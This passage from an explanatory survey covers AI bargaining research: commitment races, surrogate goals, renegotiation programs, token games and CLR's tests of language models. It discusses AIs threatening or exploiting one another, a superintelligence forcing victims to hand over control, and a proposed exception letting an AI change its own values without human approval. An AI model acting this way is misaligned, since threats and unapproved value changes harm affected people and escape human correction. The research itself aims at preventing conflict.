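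Kokotajlo replied that the blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the driver resolves to act on prior beliefs and hopes that the opponent will notice and adapt. A driver with a scanner may end up yielding to one without, so the decision to add the scanner depends on what each driver expects the other to do. If each wrongly expects the other to have a scanner, both may drive blind and crash. The commenter also argued that in acausal bargaining either side can cut off communication by declining to simulate the other, so it happens only if both expect to gain. Kokotajlo answered that this blocks communication in only one direction, because the other agent can still simulate the one that refused.

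A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, relied on a similar idea (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other party until it has made its own commitment. The author became less certain within a day, because the argument assumed that both parties could think clearly before finalising their commitments. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and withdrew the claim that resisting influence is easy. The author kept a more modest hope that, if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method could stop the overlap from turning into a disaster.

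### Kokotajlo's later view

Kokotajlo agreed with most of what Yudkowsky had written. An agent that follows the acceptance rule is not a consequentialist by Kokotajlo's narrow definition, and he thought agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. He was less confident about the AGIs people will actually build. Experts asked for a theory of rationality will usually offer one that is consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, and developers might build an AI on it. An AI might also pick up such reasoning early because it works well when no other agents are involved. By the time it could modify itself to reason better, it might already be in a commitment race.

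In a later reply to Dai, he gave several reasons for optimism. Bullying works if most other agents are narrow consequentialists, but if many of them have defences against exploitation, a bully wastes resources, gets into fights and may provoke the others to unite against it. Real agents are also unlikely to start out as narrow consequentialists unless someone designs them that way, because evolution and culture tend to instil defences. AIs could learn from the long human record of fairness norms, including how well those norms worked between cultures. They could also postpone thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until they had found a good way to bargain.

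Kokotajlo also suggested looking beyond conventional decision theories, for example to an agent that maximises expected utility but refuses any action that sets off a built-in exploitation detector. DiGiovanni objected that other agents might adopt equally rigid rules against compromising. Kokotajlo accepted that these agents could still do terrible things to one that refused to yield, even if they gained nothing from doing so, and that resisting exploitation might then not be worth it.

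He expected a society of AGIs to cooperate at least as well as dath ilan, a fictional civilisation that Yudkowsky invented as a model of good coordination. Dai thought this far too optimistic. He argued that people often give in to threats and governments negotiate with terrorists, so AIs that learn from people or defer to them may be no better. Kokotajlo pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare where governments work. He expected AIs with human-level skill to squabble, fight occasionally and then form a stable government.

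Dai replied that exploitation could become much worse than it is among humans. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content, but a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control. Kokotajlo accepted that AIs that defer to humans would perform at roughly human level, and said they accounted for a good part of the risk he saw. He thought that naive consequentialists, built knowingly or by accident, might account for even more of it. He still ranked the problem among his top priorities, perhaps first, and did not think the reasons for optimism had resolved it.

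### Bargaining with programs

Much of this debate concerned agents that either make a rigid demand or give in to one. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) described agents with more options. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each choose a program that can make their demands depend on the other's program. Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

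The model has two phases, separated by the moment when both agents know which program the other has committed to. Before that moment, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- commit to a program, or to limits on which program it will use;
- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for instance by thinking longer or developing better ways to make commitments credible.

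The two programs then bargain. The agents either divide the resource or make incompatible demands and do whatever they said they would do in that case.

Closing a channel works like the blindfold described earlier. Alice may want to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet make credible. Until she can, she may close her channel so that Bob has no reason to make a high demand early. Bob may be doing the same.

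DiGiovanni assumed that all commitments are credible and that neither side has the kind of private information that can explain war, so any remaining conflict must have another cause. He also left out third parties, and therefore any concern for reputation, which Kokotajlo had counted as a restraint on bullying. He did not assume that the agents commit simultaneously, share a decision theory or predict each other accurately.

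Later in 2026, DiGiovanni used this model in *Taboo "equilibrium"* to ask why such agents wouldn't always make compatible demands. He considered three ways Bob might try to avoid a clash.

Bob could read Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice may have written it to demand more from anyone who looks, since looking suggests a willingness to adapt. Suppose they are bargaining over 100, Bob expects to get 30 if he looks, and conflict is worth nothing to him. If he thinks demanding 50 without looking has an 80% chance of being compatible with Alice's demand, he expects to get 40 that way. He may therefore accept a 20% risk of conflict rather than look.

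Alice may also want Bob to look, since that would prevent a clash. But removing the penalty from her program is not enough, because Bob must decide whether to look before he knows what the program contains. She would have to convince him beforehand that looking is safe, which is similar to the promise that Friendly could not easily make credible.

Bob could choose a program blindly but have it lower his demand whenever the two sides' demands are incompatible. Alice then has a reason to demand more from any such program. Kokotajlo had given a similar answer to a commenter who recommended conditional commitments. He said that an agent needs time to work out which exceptions to allow. In that time, it may learn that some rival will threaten it regardless, and it may then make an exception for that rival.

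If Alice and Bob make decisions in nearly the same way, each might reason that whatever it chooses, the other will choose too, and both could make a fair demand. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. DiGiovanni argued in 2023 that competition need not remove these differences. The best bargaining method depends on whom an agent bargains with, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

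### Why not assume a Nash equilibrium?

Game theorists usually predict that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni considered this a very strong assumption for commitment races. The agents can choose from a huge range of conditional commitments, and each may have a reason not to find out what the other has chosen. An agent that learns enough to make an equilibrium likely could end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it.

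DiGiovanni considered several defences of the assumption. Rational agents might learn to predict each other from past behaviour, and some formal results suggest they would. But Bob's earlier decisions reflected beliefs about other agents that he has since revised. The earlier stakes may also have been much lower, so Alice can't be sure how to extrapolate. Each agent might instead predict the other by asking what it would do in the other's place. DiGiovanni thought it more realistic that rational agents fall into several clusters and that this method works only within a cluster. Another defence is that the theory fits observed behaviour, but he replied that people routinely depart from it even in much simpler games.

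Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a standard extension of the theory, allows for uncertainty about the other player's private information. It still assumes that each player correctly anticipates how the other will act on that information, which is the assumption in dispute. DiGiovanni proposed treating each AI as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, and asking what it would plausibly believe about the other AI and why.

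This approach avoids an implausible assumption but gives up a definite prediction. In the earlier 60/40 example, both agents commit in one case out of 25 in equilibrium. Without the equilibrium, the rate depends entirely on what the agents believe, and DiGiovanni gave no estimate of it. He argued that none of the three methods guarantees compatible demands. He said explicitly that he was not claiming that making incompatible demands or risking conflict is inevitable or rational.

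DiGiovanni's reasoning resembles Kokotajlo's, but he was wary of the term "commitment races". He found it helpful in some contexts, but thought it carried associations that his argument did not need. He also doubted explanations such as "Bob doesn't want to be exploited" or "Bob reasons as if he moves first", unless someone also shows why Bob would expect to do better that way. If Alice offers to make a breakdown less destructive, Bob has a reason to ignore the offer only if he expects that responding would leave him worse off. Taken literally, the idea of moving first might suggest that Bob should ignore any such offer because responding would mean moving second, but DiGiovanni was not convinced by this.

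## 2022 to 2026: Making failed bargaining less costly

If capable agents may still make incompatible demands, one response is to accept that bargaining will sometimes fail and to make failure less destructive. Clifton's 2020 agenda had already listed simulated war and surrogate goals as ways to do this. By 2025 the idea was central to CLR's conceptual research. In its annual review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) said this research aimed to get AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) to prevent catastrophic conflict.

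DiGiovanni gave two reasons for this choice in the April 2026 agenda. First, agents can benefit from an SPI without agreeing on what a fair deal is. Second, the main kinds of SPI leave each side's demands unchanged, so they don't expose an agent to exploitation or make a clash more likely, as long as the prospect of using an SPI doesn't itself change what the agents demand.

### What makes an improvement safe

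In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) considered players who each have a representative play a game for them. By default, each player tells their representative to play the original game as well as possible. The players could instead agree to tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if they guarantee every player a payoff at least as high as under the default instructions.

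The players need only mild assumptions about their representatives and don't have to predict how they will play. For instance, they can assume that representatives avoid any strategy that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way.

### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain surrogate goals with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him, and Alice wants him out of the local market. She can threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob therefore gives his agent the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, which the agent cares about as much as preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her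 the same and is as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob is not harmed.

Alice has to believe the agent really has this goal. She also needs a reason to switch, since the two threats are otherwise equally good for her. DiGiovanni's version gives her one by making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that a threat against it works equally well but takes slightly fewer resources.

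Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave like Bob's agent. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe surrogate threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both the same way. One method instructed the model to adopt the surrogate goal. Another fine-tuned it to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. A three-step method had the model detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals. The fresh context matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context reveals that the threat is harmless.

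Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did far better than instructions alone. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and instructions sometimes worsened the models' behaviour in other situations. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The agents could only give in or refuse. The experiments also covered only the target's side of the arrangement, not whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal and redirect its threats.

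### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program keeps its original demands but adds a less destructive fallback if bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, agents A and B bargain over which values to give a successor AI. A's program demands 50 per cent whatever happens. B's program demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

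The renegotiation version of each program first checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If not, it acts as the original program would. If so, it makes the same demand as the original, but after a clash it proposes that both agents attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. If the two proposals match, the agents do that instead.

For example, suppose the device leaves both agents with 0 and the takeover contest is worth 25 to each. Renegotiation then raises the payoffs from (0, 0) to (25, 25), although A still demands 50 and B still demands 80. If the original demands had been compatible, the agents would never have used the fallback.

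### A guaranteed minimum

An SPI benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each agent still has to want to adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) looked for conditions under which agents would. In their model, players submit programs that can read one another, and each player picks the program that looks best given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the others.

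The three authors proved that, under certain assumptions, players will be willing to use programs that together guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. In one of their examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one client and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both clients get 0. The lowest payoff either client receives in an efficient outcome is 1, so each is guaranteed at least 1, which the assistants can achieve by falling back to the third slot.

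The guarantee is much weaker in the doomsday example. If A and B can divide the 100 in any way, giving all of it to either agent is efficient, so the guaranteed minimum is (0, 0), the same payoffs the agents get from the device. Moving to the contest worth (25, 25) is an SPI, but the theorem doesn't show that both agents would choose it.

The theorem helps when conflict is worse than surrendering everything. If the device left each agent with −100, the guarantee would raise both to 0. DiGiovanni's agenda describes the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. That description is accurate only for the most extreme demands. If A conceded to B's demand for 80, it would keep 20, but the theorem guarantees A only 0.

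The −100 case also helps explain why the result holds. Each program has a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program, and the agents choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. A adds every outcome that gives B exactly 0 and A at least 0, and B does the same with the roles reversed, so the added outcomes overlap at (0, 0). A risks little by adding these outcomes, because they give B no more than surrendering completely would, and so no reason to bargain harder. If A also offered B a fallback worth 25, B might reject the outcomes A likes best to get it. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that the minimum can't be raised in general, because there are always some beliefs under which players won't improve on it.

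They assume that players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and choose their programs independently. A player that expects to do equally well with or without an extra fallback must choose to include it. Each player must also be certain that the others won't punish it for renegotiating or for adding these fallbacks.

The assumption about punishment has turned out to be a weak point. Lukas Finnveden noticed that the paper's algorithm offers its fallback to any program that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively that program bargains. The other agent then has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. DiGiovanni thought making the offer conditional would fix this, but as of April 2026 he had not formally confirmed that it works.

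### Why an agent might opt out

An SPI is safe for any given set of original strategies, but the prospect of using one can change which strategies agents choose. Suppose that in the doomsday example, if B demands 80, A is equally likely to settle for 20 or hold out for 50. A always accepts an equal split. The table shows average payoffs for this invented case.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B demands 50 | B demands 80 |
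|---|---|---|
| **Failure sets off the device** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **Failure leads to the contest** | 50, 50 | 22.5, 52.5 |

Both agents do at least as well with the contest as with the device, whatever B demands. But B prefers to demand 50 if bargaining failure leads to the device and 80 if it leads to the contest, so the fallback reduces A's average from 50 to 22.5. A would do better if B knew in advance that A would refuse the fallback.

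DiGiovanni expects agents to accept an SPI only if accepting doesn't encourage higher demands. He suggests two ways to make this precise. Under participation independence, B demands what it would have demanded if A had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, B demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that A would not take part. If B expects A to accept the fallback and therefore commits to 80 before seeing A's program, B satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni was unsure of the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence, but the table shows one reason A might want it. Either condition also requires A to verify what B would have done in other circumstances, which is the difficulty Clippy had with Friendly's promise.

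An agent might also refuse to use an SPI in order to appear aggressive. James Faville and Finnveden suggested that agents may base their demands on crude facts about each other, such as whether the other uses SPIs at all, because responding to finer details could leave them open to exploitation. If agents demand more from anyone willing to use an SPI, an agent that refuses could get a better deal.

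The agents may also disagree about which SPI to use. A might propose a contest that each side is equally likely to win, while B proposes one that favours B. If the proposals don't match, the device goes off. The 2024 theorem solves only part of this problem, because the agents must still bargain over anything above the guaranteed minimum. Oesterheld accepted that choosing an SPI can be as hard as settling the original dispute, but argued that in some games the choice matters less, because every SPI that leaves no room for further improvement makes one of the outcomes much better.

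### The justification gap

Oesterheld also identified a gap in the original argument for SPIs. Showing that an SPI is better than the default doesn't show that it is better than every alternative. Suppose Bob's agent would by default give in to half of Alice's threats. A surrogate goal improves on that default, but Bob might do better still with an agent that never gives in.

DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to close this gap by removing the need for a special default. In their approach, an agent can add a renegotiation clause to any program it is considering, including one that never gives in. Oesterheld suggested that Bob adopt the surrogate goal first and leave decisions about other commitments to an agent that already minds surrogate threats as much as real ones.

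The researcher Vojta Kovarik doubted that people would keep to such an order. In his example, a caravan agrees to treat bandits' water guns as real weapons. Once the bandits carry water guns, the caravan has a reason to resist more often, and bandits who foresee this will keep their real weapons. One reader replied that the point is for the caravan to commit not to resist more often, and that an AI that would go back on the arrangement is badly designed. Kovarik largely agreed about the value of commitment but thought he and the reader were framing the problem differently.

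Oesterheld replied to a similar worry about people hiring tougher representatives by pointing out that someone might hire their usual lawyer, and that it may be hard to tell how tough different lawyers are. But he has also acknowledged a version of the problem that unfolds over time. Someone who knows that an AI with a surrogate goal will manage their resources in 20 years may make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train their AI systems.

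### Token games

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require one party to verify how the other makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) constructed SPIs from promises that others can check by watching what the players did. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce these promises, and the parties could make their own decisions instead of delegating them to a transparent representative.

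In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Before acting, each country secretly writes down "announcement" or "navy", and they reveal their choices together. They have promised to carry out the plan agreed for whichever combination results. This is a token game, meaning that the written choices have no effect except through that promise.

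| Choices | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If both write "navy", a coin toss decides between war and two peaceful announcements. The other improvements come from outcomes the countries would not normally reach, such as one of them taking the whole seaway. For instance, if only the first country writes "navy", a lottery gives it a two-thirds chance of taking the whole seaway and the other country a one-third chance.

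The token game turns every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, each country's best choice stays the same whatever it expects the other to do. This removes the incentive to demand more, which arises when only failure becomes less harmful. But the improvements have to come from value that would otherwise go unused. The method can't help if the game already has two different efficient outcomes that the players might reach by default, as in an ordinary dispute over how to split a fixed sum.

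In November 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) added other kinds of commitment, including payments between players and deals with outsiders. Deals with outsiders can work even in a game of Chicken where the drivers' payoffs add up to 6 unless both go straight, which gives each −9. The drivers play a token game and promise that, if both choose "straight", they will avoid the crash and pay 24 to an outsider, splitting the payment so that each still ends up with −9.

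The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance, and the drivers split the price. If each driver chooses "straight" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers' incentives stay the same, each gains a fixed sum, and nobody crashes. But this assumes that players can transfer any amount of utility without loss, which is a strong assumption if the payment must hurt as much as a crash.

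Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments in token games made SPIs much more common and increased their benefits. But it also tended to make choosing an SPI harder, because players can use payments to shift gains between them. Random payoffs are weak evidence of how often real disputes would have SPIs, but the results suggest a trade-off between having more SPIs and being able to agree on one.

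### How the option could be lost

DiGiovanni's agenda is mainly about keeping SPIs available until AIs need them. One danger is that agents remain able to use an SPI but lose the incentive to agree to it. This could happen if they commit to demands before adopting surrogate goals. An agent that already has a surrogate goal wants to avoid threats against that goal, so it has less reason to make inflated demands. An agent that sets its demands first lacks this reason for restraint, so others may later refuse to cooperate with its surrogate goal.

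An early decision could also rule out SPIs directly. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and thinks it would add little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge for itself what counts as a surrogate goal, when nobody could correct it.

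CLR hopes to compile a checklist of such risks and to persuade AI companies to keep SPIs available where this takes little effort. In February 2026, it held a workshop on proposals for companies. Outside participants stressed the need to clarify the concepts further and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, according to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

### What CLR has found in current models

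*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) set out a workflow for such tests and a rough account of what should count as a failure. The agenda's examples include recommending a commitment that could rule out SPIs, even at a user's request, and making a high-stakes decision without looking into SPI-like options when there is time to do so. CLR also plans to test whether models can recognise an SPI and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.

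By summer 2026 CLR had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and was building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. The agenda reports anecdotally that CLR's researchers, using models up to April 2026, had found them mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though useful for some conceptual tasks. DiGiovanni thought the range of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly. He also thought that clear failures might appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and was unsure how much tests of current models would reveal about future ones.

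### Plans for 2027

The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in the summer that very limited capacity was holding back its SPI work. It ran a four-week online course in August to find more researchers and planned to hire. Its *Research* page now lists DiGiovanni's *2027 SPI agenda plans*. He intends to keep seeking feedback from experts and wouldn't be surprised if the priorities changed.

The same page lists a late-2026 post on why an agent might expect to do better by opting out of an SPI. The post uses renegotiation as its main example and covers three obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, the signalling of aggressiveness and the problem of choosing an SPI. It also covers the conditions under which agents could overcome each obstacle.
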